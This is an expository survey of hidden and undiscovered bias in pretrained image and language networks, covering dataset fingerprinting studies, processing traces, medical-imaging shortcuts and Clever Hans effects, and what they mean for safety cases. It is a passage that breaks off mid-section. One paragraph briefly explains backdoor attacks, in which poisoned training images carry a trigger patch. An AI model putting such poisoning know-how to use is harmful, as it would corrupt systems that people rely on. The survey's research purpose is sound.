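# Hidden and undiscovered bias in pretrained and open-source neural networks, and what it means for safety assurance

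## What hidden bias in a reused model is

A hidden bias in a reused model is a systematic dependence or weakness that the usual measurements do not show and that may come from data the model's current user has never seen. It can arise wherever one organisation builds on a neural network that another has trained, which is now common in image recognition, medical imaging and language software. For example, a firm that wants a camera system to detect pedestrians might download an image model that a research laboratory trained on many millions of web photographs, then train it a little further on its own street images. The detector does well on the firm's test images. But nobody at the firm has looked at the web photographs, and the firm does not know what the network learned from them besides what people look like.

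A network of this kind is a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, a program feeds it an image, compares the output with the right answer and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this many times over the whole dataset. Training reduces the error regardless of how the network reaches its answers. The network computes intermediate lists of numbers between the pixels and the output. These are called internal representations or features, and they contain most of what the network has learned.

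These representations turned out to be useful well beyond the task that produced them. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) recounts that ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs in a thousand classes, began as a hard recognition problem. After 2012, researchers found that features learned on it transfer to other tasks, and it became common to train a network once on a large general dataset (pretraining) and then adapt it. The datasets grew as a result. YFCC has 100 million images from the photo site Flickr, and DataComp has a billion image-text pairs from a web crawl. Many such datasets define no task because their builders intended them only for pretraining.

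In a pedestrian detector, the pretrained part is typically the backbone, which turns the image into features. The head then turns the features into boxes around suspected pedestrians. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight detectors, three of which share the same backbone design, ResNet-50, a general image network with about 25 million parameters. The firm in the example attaches a new head and continues training on its street images, a step called fine-tuning, which produces the downstream model. If the laboratory published only the parameters, the network is an open-weight model. If it also published the training data and code, the model is fully open, and the firm could at least in principle inspect them.

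### What counts as a bias

A model is biased, in the descriptive sense, when its output depends systematically on something that should not affect it, or when its results are systematically worse for some kinds of input. What should not affect the output depends on the task. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of predicting patient outcomes from brain scans. Age is a recognised risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, so a model that infers age from the scan and uses it is working properly, and forcing it to ignore age would make it worse. In contrast, a pedestrian detector's output should not depend on the colour of the wall behind the pedestrian.

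Researchers define bias differently. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues use the word for differences in performance for or against a subpopulation (*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, 2021), while Liu and He use it for a dataset's failure to represent the world. The descriptive definition includes both the performance differences and any failure to represent the world that affects what a model does.

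Unfairness to groups of people is one kind of bias, but many biases don't involve it. Liu and He observe that a dataset of indoor furniture is mostly free of social bias but extremely unrepresentative of the visual world. A detector that misses anyone standing in front of a shop window would have a similar defect, which would be dangerous even if it affected all social groups equally.

Random error also differs from bias, because it has no pattern and tends to average out. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs in a driving simulator. One requirement is that in 99% of sequences of five consecutive frames, at ten frames a second, the detector must not miss any pedestrian within 80 metres in more than one frame. This allows for an isolated miss, since the detector can find the pedestrian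 in the next frame, a tenth of a second later. The next frame doesn't correct a miss caused by bias, because a person missed due to the shop window behind them is still in front of it.

Statisticians have yet another use for the word. Imagine training the same type of model many times over, each time on a fresh sample of data. For a numerical prediction, the expected squared error then splits up as

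expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise,

where bias is the gap between the average prediction of all those models and the true value, variance measures how widely the individual models scatter around their average, and noise is the part that no model can remove. A straight line through data that follow a curve has a high bias in this sense, however good the data. A more flexible model usually lowers it. Greater capability may do the opposite for the descriptive kind: Liu and He suspect that stronger networks exploit the peculiarities of their datasets better, and so cancel some of what dataset builders gain by collecting more diverse images.

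### Hidden, undiscovered and planted biases

A bias is hidden when a model has it but the usual measurements don't reveal it. It is undiscovered when nobody has identified it yet, so nobody has designed a test for it. A bias can be hidden from a particular firm but well known to everyone else.

The detectors that Li and colleagues tested illustrate hidden bias in models that a firm can download and run. The researchers labelled the pedestrians in four sets of street images by apparent age and gender, and counted how many each detector missed. On average, the detectors missed 23.75% of adults and 43.89% of children. Only 591 of the 20,115 pedestrians with an age label were children, so they have little effect on the overall miss rate. Faster R-CNN, one of the two most accurate detectors in the comparison, missed 5.24% of adults and 26.06% of children, but its overall miss rate is about 5.9%.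 A firm that computed only the overall rate would think the detector was good and would not see how often it misses children.

Li and colleagues' results on gender come closer to an undiscovered bias. Over all images, the detectors missed women 1.19 percentage points more often than men. This difference was not statistically significant, so a tester who compared only men and women would have found nothing to report. Li and colleagues then split the images by time of day. The gap was 0.09 points in daylight, but at night the detectors missed 36.57% of women and 33.20% of men. The nighttime gap was significant for six of the eight detectors. They knew of no earlier study that had examined how lighting affects such differences.

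People can also build a dependence into a model on purpose. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a few altered images to the training data, each with a trigger, such as a coloured patch, and a label the attacker has chosen. The trained network behaves normally until the trigger appears. Steinmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* that a backdoor is formally the same as an accidental bias, because an irrelevant feature is correlated with the answer in the training data. The difference is that an adversary has distorted the sample. People also create such dependences without hostile intent, as when developers add watermarks to models to mark ownership or researchers build datasets with deliberate flaws to test their methods.

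The difference between a planted trigger and an accidental bias still matters a great deal to the firm in practice. An attacker wants a trigger that ordinary inputs do not contain, whereas an accidental bias depends on things found on ordinary streets and has no culprit who knows about it. Safety engineers treat the two separately. ISO 21448, the automotive standard that Borg and colleagues followed, explicitly excludes deliberate attacks.

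### Three routes from data to bias

The first common source of hidden bias is spurious features, which are properties of the input that accompany the right answer in the training data without causing or defining it. Steinmann and colleagues' survey uses the standard example of a network trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background, so a network can score well by looking at the background, but it then fails on a landbird at the edge of a lake. That correlation exists in nature. Others arise only from how the pictures were collected, as when the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature and the landbird photographs do not. If the correlation is perfect, with every waterbird on water and every landbird on land, a network can classify all the training images correctly while ignoring the bird. A pedestrian detector could come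 to rely on zebra crossings in the same way.

Training data can also cause bias when they contain few examples of a subgroup. Li and colleagues found so few dark-skinned pedestrians in their three European image sets that they gave up labelling skin tone there. A detector trained on similar images has few examples of dark-skinned people to learn from, and its mistakes on them add little to the total error that training reduces. Scarcity suggests where to look for bias, but it doesn't establish that a bias exists or which group it affects. In the American set, which had 789 dark-skinned and 2,724 light-skinned pedestrians, the average difference in miss rate was 0.44 points and not significant, and the three detectors that did show a significant gap missed light-skinned people more often.

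Wrong or skewed labels are harder to correct than an imbalance in numbers, which developers can fix by resampling or reweighting the data. Suppose doctors have long overlooked a disease in one group of patients, so many of that group's chest X-rays are labelled healthy. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022) explains that similar image patterns then carry the label "disease" in one group and "no finding" in the other, so the network has no consistent relation to learn. Developers can hardly correct such labels without having experts label the images again.

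Jones and colleagues put the matter more exactly. They divide the content of a medical image into the features that the disease causes, X_Z, and the features that reveal which group the patient belongs to, X_A. A dataset is free of bias, on their criterion, if the group features add nothing to the prediction of the label Y once the disease features are given:

P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z).

The criterion fails if group membership is related to how common the disease is in the data, how it looks, or how doctors label it. These are called disparities of prevalence, presentation and annotation. Even a network that makes no errors on its training data will reproduce them, because the fault lies in the data.

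Simple lists of how bias enters a model tend to leave out presentation, such as how large people appear in an image, which may be why pedestrian detectors miss children. Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because they are small in the picture. The boxes around children had much the same range of sizes as those around pedestrians whom all the detectors missed, with none taller than 400 pixels or wider than 200. If they are right, adding photographs of children to the training data may help less than a sharper camera would, but if the cause is a scarcity of such photographs, more of them are needed. The miss rates fit both explanations. Jones and colleagues argue that this is normal, because different causes can produce identical patterns in the data, and only knowledge of how the data came about can distinguish them.

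It is unclear how often each route matters in practice. The review *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* attributes 38% of the bias instances it found in the literature to data representation, 21% to algorithm design and 19% to labels and annotation, but these shares reflect what researchers chose to report.

### Safety assurance and the safety case

Safety assurance is the work of establishing justified confidence, before and during use, that a system is acceptably safe. Its central document is often a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in given conditions. For road vehicles, those conditions, such as road types, weather and speeds, are called the operational design domain.

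SMIRK shows how the parts fit together. Its top-level requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, and its domain is deliberately narrow and set on rural roads. Borg and colleagues identified two hazards, a missed pedestrian and "ghost braking" for something that is not a pedestrian, which the driver would have no chance to counteract. From these they derived numerical requirements, such as that the recognition component may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. The *claim* is that the component is safe enough for its domain. The *argument* is that a component which meets the requirements derived from the hazards keeps the risk acceptable. The *evidence* has to show that the component meets them.

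That evidence consists of 34 items, a minority of which are test results. The others include a justification of the data requirements, a log of how the team generated the data and a log of model development. Some items came from formal inspections, in which reviewers read a specification individually, pooled their objections in a meeting and later checked the corrections.

Paperwork of this sort counts as evidence because a test result covers only the inputs in the test. Using that result to predict behaviour on the road requires reasons to think the test covered what matters, and those reasons come from knowing how the data arose and what they leave out. Borg and colleagues, for example, made the training images for their own project in a simulator, and concluded that this particularly limits the validity of the negative examples, the objects that are not pedestrians. They knew this from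 how they had made the data, and a good test score on simulated traffic cones would not have revealed it.

The firm that downloaded the backbone can write a data log for its own street images and a development log for its fine-tuning. For the pretraining, which shaped most of the network, it has only what the laboratory chose to publish. That may be a short description if the model is open-weight, or a billion image–text pairs that nobody has time to inspect if it is fully open. A biased feature learned in pretraining can enter the product without appearing in any document the firm controls.

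### The problem as Hu and Prakash state it

Hu and Prakash (2024), in *Open Source Machine Learning Model Safety Assurance for Embedded Edge Systems*, describe this difficulty for safety-critical edge devices, which run a network on board instead of in a data centre. Both work at SiMa.ai, a company that makes chips for such devices. They argue briefly that a model's behaviour depends on its training data, that even very large datasets carry bias, and that modern networks capture this bias, which makes their behaviour uncertain. When a product builds on an open dataset or on a network that somebody else pretrained, they say, "hidden or undiscovered bias" can make its safety much harder to assure. They propose a procedure for validating models on generated scenes.

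The statement is plausible, but it has less support than it appears to have. Hu and Prakash use "data bias" to mean features or patterns that are over-represented in a dataset, but they illustrate it with a figure of the bias-variance trade-off, where "bias" has a quite different, statistical meaning. They cite two works for the statement, and neither is about safety engineering or adapting someone else's model for a product.

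Liu and He trained networks to recognise which dataset a photograph came from, and their work has been cited as evidence that networks capture the bias of large datasets. Researchers now dispute what the result means. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) traces it to the content of the pictures and the shapes of objects, whereas *What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) attributes much of it to faint traces that resizing leaves in an image. On either account, the networks learned regularities of the datasets. Whether those regularities matter for a pedestrian detector depends a good deal on which account is right.

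For the challenge to safety assurance, they cite a paper on chest X-rays by Bernhardt and colleagues, who point out that test data with the same bias as the training data can conceal an unfair model. That paper criticizes work by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) made a parallel criticism in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues published a reply to both. Two of the Bernhardt paper's three authors later refined its argument in *No Fair Lunch*.

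Neither work shows that a bias in the downloaded network carries over to the detector the firm sells, which is what matters most to the firm. Other researchers assume this more than they demonstrate it. In their survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) write that large pretrained models acquire biases from their data and that these biases can spread to downstream applications, but they add that the sources and effects of the biases are poorly understood. Demonstrating that a bias carries over requires a different kind of experiment, in which researchers start with a known bias in a pretrained network and look for it again after fine-tuning.

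## How large datasets leave recognisable traces in networks

A pretrained network can only pass on a bias it has first learned from its data. The most direct evidence that networks learn the peculiarities of large datasets comes from "Name That Dataset", an experiment Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros introduced in 2011. They reasoned that if several datasets were all fair samples of the visual world, it should be hard to tell which one a given photograph came from.

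The experimenter takes the same number of images from each dataset, mixes them, and labels each image with the name of its dataset. A network then trains to predict these labels, just as it would train to tell cats from dogs. The experimenter tests the network on images it has never seen and counts how often it classifies them correctly. With three datasets, random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. A score well above that means the images carry some regularity specific to their dataset.

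Torralba and Efros trained a simple classifier to identify which of twelve datasets an image came from, using hand-designed summaries of each image. It scored well above chance. They also found that a model trained on one dataset did poorly on others, even when the task was the same, such as recognising cars. Over the next decade, researchers built much larger and more varied datasets, partly to reduce such bias.

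### The experiment on web-scale datasets

Liu and He repeated the experiment on the newer kind of dataset. They mainly used YFCC, DataComp and CC, which contains 12 million image-text pairs from the web. They trained a network with 27 million parameters on a million images from each dataset and tested it on another 10,000 from each. The network correctly classified 84.7% of the test images by dataset.

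They then added three more datasets (ImageNet, the Wikipedia collection WIT and the web collection LAION) and ran all 20 possible combinations of three. Accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%, and 16 of the 20 combinations gave more than 80%. The other four are the only ones that contain both DataComp and LAION. Those two come from the same web archive, Common Crawl, and their builders filtered them in a similar way, so it makes sense that networks confuse them.

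Even a network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4% on the main trio. People did much worse. Liu and He asked 20 machine-learning researchers to sort 100 images each, with no time limit and with labelled examples to browse as they went. The researchers averaged 45.4%, and only two got more than half right. The 14 who had worked in computer vision did no better than the rest.

Liu and He ran a control to test whether the network was only memorising its training images. They divided images from YFCC alone at random into three false "datasets". With few images, the network memorised them and reached 100% on the training set, but it scored about 33% on new images, as guessing would. With 100,000 images per set, it could not learn even the training labels. On the real datasets, more training images raised the accuracy on new ones, so the network had found patterns that the images of each dataset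 share.

The most relevant result for a firm that downloads a backbone concerns self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels. Liu and He took a network that had learned by filling in hidden parts of images, froze its parameters, and trained a single linear layer on top to identify which dataset an image came from. Accuracy was 78.4% when the network had been pretrained on the three datasets and 76.2% when it had been pretrained on ImageNet alone. Pretraining had not required the network to record an image's source, but its general-purpose features still contained much of that information in a form a linear layer could use.

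These results don't show what the patterns are. Liu and He first suspected compression or colour artefacts, so they tested for them by damaging all the images before training. Accuracy was 78% to 81% with blurred images, 75% to 77% with added noise, and 78.4% with images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. Liu and He concluded that the networks were using more than low-level traces.

### Content and nuisance

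Saleknia and Sabokrou thought that conclusion premature. They were puzzled that a network with 7,000 parameters could easily beat trained researchers at a task that supposedly required understanding pictures. They looked at the raw files and noticed that the datasets differ in image size. Most images about 100 pixels across come from DataComp, while CC is the most common source of images about 640 pixels across.

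Liu and He pointed out that a network cannot use image size directly, because the software resizes every image before the network receives it. But resizing also leaves marks, since enlarging a small image smooths it and shrinking a large one discards detail. Saleknia and Sabokrou argue that these marks identify the dataset, and that adding blur or noise does not reliably remove them.

To separate the two kinds of information, they treat an image as a pair (S, N), where S is its content, such as objects and scenes, and N is the nuisance, such as compression and resizing marks. Let p_i(s, n) be the probability of content s together with nuisance n in dataset i. With equally many images from each dataset, the best possible classifier chooses the dataset with the largest

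p_i(s, n).

The best classifier that uses content alone first sums over all the nuisance values, and chooses the dataset with the largest

p_i(s) = ∫ p_i(s, n) dn.

Saleknia and Sabokrou use "semantic bias" to mean the accuracy of the second classifier. The first classifier can never do worse on average, because it can ignore n. A high score on whole images therefore doesn't show how much of that score content can explain.

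Three of their experiments concern the nuisance part. In the first, they generated meaningless textures by computer and gave them to networks already trained on the three datasets. Of 1,000 textures measuring 100 × 100 pixels, each of the three networks assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. At 640 × 640 pixels, each assigned between 493 and 571 to CC. Random guessing would assign about 333 to each dataset. The textures had no meaningful content, so size alone had shifted the answers, strongly for the small images and more moderately for the large ones.

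In the second, they shrank every image to 112 × 112 pixels and then enlarged it to the usual 224 × 224, to even out the marks. Accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%. Shrinking also destroys fine detail, so some of the drop may come from lost image content.

The third experiment seems the most dramatic but is harder to interpret. Each image was shrunk and enlarged again, and the result was subtracted from the original, leaving only what resizing had changed. Networks trained on these differences scored 88% to 89%, higher than networks trained on the images themselves. But resizing mostly removes fine detail, including the outlines of objects, so the differences still contain some of the images' content.

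### Does clustering measure content?

In the second half of their argument, Saleknia and Sabokrou measure content without training on dataset names. They pass each image through DINOv2, a self-supervised network that Meta trained to give nearly the same features for differently cropped, rescaled and recoloured versions of one picture. They compress each image's features to 20 numbers, use a standard algorithm to sort the images into three clusters, and match clusters to datasets in whichever way gives the highest accuracy, which is 46.95%. The same procedure recovers the ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, with 81.8% accuracy, so it can separate images by content when the content forms clear groups.

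Saleknia and Sabokrou describe 46.95% as near chance, which favours their argument, since chance is 33.3%. A more serious concern is their assumption that DINOv2 features capture only content, which they tested themselves. They enlarged DataComp images with a program that sharpens detail but keeps the content, then trained a linear layer on frozen DINOv2 features to tell the enlarged copies from the originals. It was right 76.61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The features therefore carry some information other than content, so the assumption is not strictly true.

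They argue that clustering ignores this nuisance, because it scored 50.01% on the same pairs. That is a fair answer to the worry that resizing marks inflate their figure, but the figure may instead be too low. Clustering picks up the broadest divisions among pictures and can miss any difference that does not form a group of its own. Suppose outdoor scenes make up 40% of one dataset and 20% of another. The datasets differ in content, yet outdoor scenes from both will land in the same cluster. A linear layer trained on the same features to identify which of the three datasets a picture came from reached 66.91%, partly from content and partly from nuisance. The clustering score is better read as a low estimate of the difference in content.

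Experiments that strip the pixels away give a higher estimate. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* converted the images of the same three datasets into other forms and trained a new classifier on each:

| What the classifier receives | Accuracy (chance 33.3%) |
|---|---|
| Original images | 82.0% |
| Object outlines only | 73.2% |
| A map of which pixels belong to which kind of object | 69.8% |
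| A paragraph describing the image | 66.1% |
| A one-sentence caption | 63.8% |
| Labelled boxes around objects | 61.9% |
| New pictures generated from the captions | 58.1% |
| The image's average colour | 48.5% |

The new pictures are the most informative case because one image generator drew all of them from one-sentence captions. They contain no original pixels, and the original file sizes could not affect them directly. The classifier still identified the source dataset for 58.1% of them, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. File size and image quality may have had an indirect effect, for example if the captioning model wrote vaguer captions for small, blurry images, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. The content of these datasets therefore differs noticeably, and resizing marks probably account for much of the remaining accuracy.

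### Why a meaningless trace matters for safety

The distinction between content and nuisance is essential for building a representative dataset, but it matters less for safety. A resizing mark can become a spurious feature even though it has nothing to do with whether there is a pedestrian in the picture.

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, examined 47 pretrained image networks for such traces. They trained linear classifiers on top of the frozen networks to predict how a picture had been processed. For many CLIP-type networks, which learn by matching images to captions, the classifiers identified which of six levels of JPEG compression a picture had with more than 80% accuracy, against about 17% by chance. The levels were mild enough that people often cannot see the difference. The researchers also blacked out the central 95%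 of each picture to remove most of its content. For all the CLIP-type networks, the classifiers then identified the camera's maker more than 20% of the time, against 11% by chance.

They then tested whether the traces affect recognition, using a simple classifier that labelled each test image by finding the training images with the most similar features. When the researchers gave training images of the wrong classes the same compression as the test image, and those of the right class a different one, accuracy dropped markedly for some networks. When they assigned compression at random, so that it was not correlated with the class, accuracy was only slightly below normal.

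A second test used 730 pairs of photographs. Each pair showed the same scene, taken once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, the network had to find its partner in a collection. Every network did worse when the other pictures in the collection came from the same type of camera as the given photograph. One network that had been nearly perfect fell below 85%.

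The same conditions could arise by accident in a pedestrian detector's training data. Suppose the firm has few night images with people in them and buys more from a supplier, while its own cars record plenty of empty streets at night. If the supplier compresses its files more heavily, heavy compression will be correlated with pedestrians in the training data. In a customer's car, every frame has the same compression, so compression no longer indicates whether a person is present, and a detector that relied on it would miss people. Test images from the same two sources would not expose the problem. Ramos and colleagues did not study detectors or fine-tuned networks, so how often this happens in practice is an open question.

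Self-supervised networks such as DINOv2 were the least affected, perhaps because their training deliberately varies colour and sharpness. Ramos and colleagues tested this by training a CLIP-type model with and without such variation, and found that the variation greatly reduced both the processing traces and their effect on recognition. Variation may not be the whole explanation, since SigLIP, another family of caption-matching models, holds less information about compression even though its training does not use heavy variation.

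### Chest X-rays

Chest X-rays allow a stricter test because they all show the same part of the body in much the same pose. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, took 100,000 frontal X-rays from each of four public collections, three American and one Spanish. They kept each patient's images together in either the training or the test set, so that the network could not succeed by recognising patients. They gave all the images the same file format and size, cropped them to the lungs, and covered the upper corners, where machine markings tend to appear.

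A ResNet-50 network reached an F1 score of 99.28 out of 100. F1 combines the share of the network's answers that are right with the share of true cases that it finds. The network scored 98.96 when the researchers blacked out everything except the lungs, heart and nearby vessels, and 93.67 when they shrank the images to 32 × 32 pixels. When they shuffled all the pixels, which destroys every shape and texture but keeps the overall mix of brightness, the score fell to 62.52, still above the chance level of about 25.

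Dack and Dai conclude that pixel intensity and texture drive the result and that anatomy is largely irrelevant. The claim about intensity and texture is well supported, but the claim about anatomy is too strong, because a network that received only organ outlines scored 88.62. In the Spanish collection, for instance, the lungs fill more of the picture. This difference could come from the patients, how staff position them, or how the collection's builders cropped the files.

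If a disease is more common in one collection than in another, a network trained on both can improve its score by recognising the collection, much as pathology models can learn to recognise the hospital an image came from. Dack and Dai showed that this cue is available and extremely easy for a network to detect. They did not train any network to diagnose disease, so their study does not show whether diagnostic models use it.

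### Text datasets and the models trained on them

Many public datasets for training language models start from the same web archive, Common Crawl, and differ mainly in how their builders extracted, filtered and deduplicated the pages. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained a small language model to identify which dataset a single text came from. It was right 74.8% of the time on three datasets with very similar filtering (C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb), compared with 33.3% by chance. On C4 and FineWeb alone it reached 88%, while two machine-learning researchers who had studied examples averaged 63%.

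Formatting explains part of this. After the researchers removed line breaks, lists and similar marks, accuracy on the pair fell to 72.4%. A classifier that used only word counts, not word order, reached 63.5%. When another language model rewrote every text and dropped unnecessary formatting, accuracy was 66.0%. As in the image studies, no single feature accounts for the result.

The differences also affect how well a model works on other text. Mansour and Heckel measured this by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. A model trained on C4 had a perplexity of 30.5 on new text from C4 but 46.1 on text from RefinedWeb. A model trained on RefinedWeb had a perplexity of 35.1 on the same RefinedWeb text. A model trained on the same total amount of text, drawn equally from seven datasets, came second on each of them and first on two outside benchmarks. Liu and He saw a similar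 pattern when they pretrained image networks on single datasets and on a mixture. Mixing sources seems to be a simple way to dilute the peculiarities of each, though it cannot dilute those that all the sources share.

Mansour and Heckel then tested whether these traces carry over from the data to a trained model's output, which is the question that matters most for reused models. They took three public language models, each trained on a different dataset, and had them generate text from a single starting word or word fragment. A classifier trained only on the original datasets identified the right dataset for 89.15% of the generated texts, almost the same as its 89.76% on the original data. The starting words came from each model's own training data, which may have helped slightly but can hardly explain such high accuracy. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* reports a similar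 result for images. With a separate image generator trained on each of its three datasets, a classifier matched 77.6% of the generated pictures to the right dataset.

These traces give users of an open-weight model a limited way to estimate what it was trained on. Mansour and Heckel classified random output from a model trained on several sources and used the results to estimate roughly how much of its training data came from each. The estimates were close for most sources and worse for two that overlap. The method needs samples of the candidate sources, so it cannot detect a source that nobody thought to include.

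However, not every trace in a model comes from its data. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) first confirmed that a classifier could tell the output of six public models apart 85.0% of the time, against 16.7% by chance. They then trained their own models on identical data. A classifier could tell apart three models of different sizes 55.6% of the time, and three that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data, 46.1% of the time, against 33.3% by chance in both cases. These weaker traces faded during training and seem to consist largely of small differences in how often a model uses particular words, which Suzuki and colleagues think are unlikely to matter in practice.

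In all of these experiments, a classifier's accuracy measures how recognisable a dataset or model is, and something highly recognisable can still be harmless. Linking the data to a bias that matters requires a test for that particular bias.

### Which pretraining data predict a measured bias

*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of 26 such tests on 131 CLIP-type models, which covered 26 pretraining datasets and 55 architectures. Each test measures whether a model places one group closer to pleasant words or pictures than another group. Some of the groups are people, defined by race, gender or age, and others are things such as flowers and insects.

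The measurement uses the models' features. For an item w, a set A of pleasant examples and a set B of unpleasant ones, let

s(w, A, B) = (average similarity of w to A) − (average similarity of w to B).

For two groups X and Y, such as flowers and insects, the size of the bias is

d = (average of s over X − average of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over both groups).

If d is zero, the model associates both groups equally with pleasantness. A positive d means that it associates X more strongly with pleasantness. The researchers always chose X to be the group that people tend to favour in psychological studies.

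Ghate and colleagues then ran a regression over all 3,406 results and found that the pretraining dataset predicted d, while architecture, number of parameters and dataset size had no significant effect. Compared with models trained on CC12M (CC in the experiments above), d was 0.608 higher for models trained on DFN, whose builders used a neural network to choose the image-text pairs. It was 0.360 higher for DataComp and 0.333 higher for LAION. For a firm choosing a backbone, this suggests that the origin of the training data deserves at least as much attention as the design of the network.

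Part of the 0.608 could reflect competence rather than prejudice. The regression pools all the tests, and by far the largest effects were for flowers against insects and musical instruments against weapons, where a model may well score higher simply because it has learned more about the world. Consistent with this, models with stronger associations of these two kinds also did better on a collection of 35 image tasks, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.82. For the tests on people, the correlation was positive for race when the test used only images (0.35), negative for gender in two settings, and insignificant in most others.

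The study is also observational. The 26 datasets differ in many ways, so a regression cannot isolate which difference matters. Ghate and colleagues suspect that CC12M scores low because its builders replaced people's names with a generic word for "person", which removes some signals about social groups. They did not test this by training otherwise identical models with and without the names.

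## How pretraining turns accidents of the data into features

A large dataset contains far more regularities than a network can turn into features. The ones it learns depend on the training task, because training strengthens whatever reduces the error on that task. If the task is to classify pictures that people have labelled as cats or dogs, the useful regularities mostly concern cats and dogs. Most large pretrained networks are instead self-supervised, or unsupervised. Their designers set an artificial task, such as matching a picture to its caption, and hope that the features learned from it will be useful for other tasks.

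### What the training task rewards

SimCLR, a widely used method of this kind, makes two altered copies of each photograph by cropping it at random, shifting its colours and blurring it. The network has to give the two copies similar features, and copies of other photographs different ones. If z_i and z_j are the features of the two copies, sim measures how similar two sets of features are, and τ is a constant, the error for copy i is

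error = −log [ exp(sim(z_i, z_j)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(z_i, z_k)/τ) ],

where the sum runs over all the other copies the network is processing at the time. The error is small whenever the partner is much more similar than the rest. Nothing in the formula specifies which properties of the picture should make it so.

Random cropping makes the middle of a picture count more than its edges. Two crops that each span 60% of the picture's width will always both contain the middle, but they will both contain a point one-tenth of the way in from one edge only about 6% of the time. A feature that describes the middle therefore matches across the two crops much more reliably than one that describes an edge, and training strengthens it.

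CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was trained to match images from the internet with their captions. The caption of a photograph of a refuse truck may well include the company name painted on the truck, so reading the name is an easy way to find the match. Recognising a face helps in the same way when the caption names the person. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) uses these two mechanisms to explain why some well-known pretrained networks give right answers for the wrong reasons.

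### Clever Hans in the X-ray department

Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that it was responding to small, unintended changes in its handler's posture and expression (*Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*). *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) applied the name to AI models that exploit irrelevant cues. Most later work concerned models trained with labels, but Kauffmann and colleagues looked for the effect in networks trained without them.

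Their medical example imitates the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when few X-rays of infected patients existed. They combined 2,597 older chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all negative, with 535 from a public collection on GitHub, 342 of them positive. They computed features with PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP further trained on radiology images and their captions. They then trained a simple classifier on these features to detect COVID-19.

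The classifier reached 88.6% accuracy on the test set, averaged over positive and negative cases. It classified every NIH image correctly but wrongly flagged 40% of the negative images from GitHub, which resemble real clinical conditions more closely because they come from many sources. The overall false positive rate was only 14% because most of the negative test images came from the NIH.

To find out what the features respond to, Kauffmann and colleagues used a method called BiLRP. For two images x and x′, the network's measure of similarity is the sum of the products of their features:

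similarity = Σ_k Φ_k(x) · Φ_k(x′).

An older method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), starts from one feature and works backwards through the network. At each layer it divides the value among the inputs in proportion to what they contributed, until every patch i of the image has a share R_ik(x) of feature k. BiLRP multiplies the shares from the two images:

B(i, j) = Σ_k R_ik(x) · R_jk(x′).

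B(i, j) is the part of the similarity that comes from pairing patch i in the first image with patch j in the second. Suppose a feature has the value 3 in one X-ray, with 2.5 from a printed label and 0.5 from the lungs, and the value 4 in another, with 3 from the label and 1 from the lungs. The feature adds 3 × 4 = 12 to the similarity. Pairing the two labels accounts for 7.5 of this, pairing the two sets of lungs accounts for only 0.5, and pairing a label with lungs accounts for the remaining 4.

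In the pairs of COVID-19 X-rays that Kauffmann and colleagues show, the similarity came mainly from text-like annotations on both images. BiLRP revealed this without any record of the images' origins and before anyone had chosen a diagnostic task. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, attributes the reliance on text to the original CLIP in *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*. If so, the reliance persisted through the further training on medical images.

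The X-ray example has two weaknesses as evidence against the pretrained model. The test set had only 25 negative GitHub images, so the 40% is ten images, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 23% to 59%. The classifier's training data were also badly confounded. All 272 positive images came from GitHub and 2,552 of the 2,720 negative ones came from the NIH, so any classifier could do well by recognising the source. PubMedCLIP made the source easy to recognise from text, but the people who combined the two collections had already made it predictive of the label.

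### Logos on trucks and people beside fish

The tests on ordinary photographs give clearer evidence because they include a network trained with labels for comparison. Kauffmann and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the features of pretrained networks, including SimCLR and a similar method called Barlow Twins, to distinguish eight kinds of truck and sixteen kinds of fish. BiLRP showed that CLIP matched two refuse trucks partly by a logo in the corner of each picture. In the fish pictures, all the unsupervised networks responded to people and hardly at all to the fish.

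They then changed the test images so that these cues no longer helped. For the trucks, they put a logo on every image. For the fish, they kept only pictures with people in them and rebalanced the classes.

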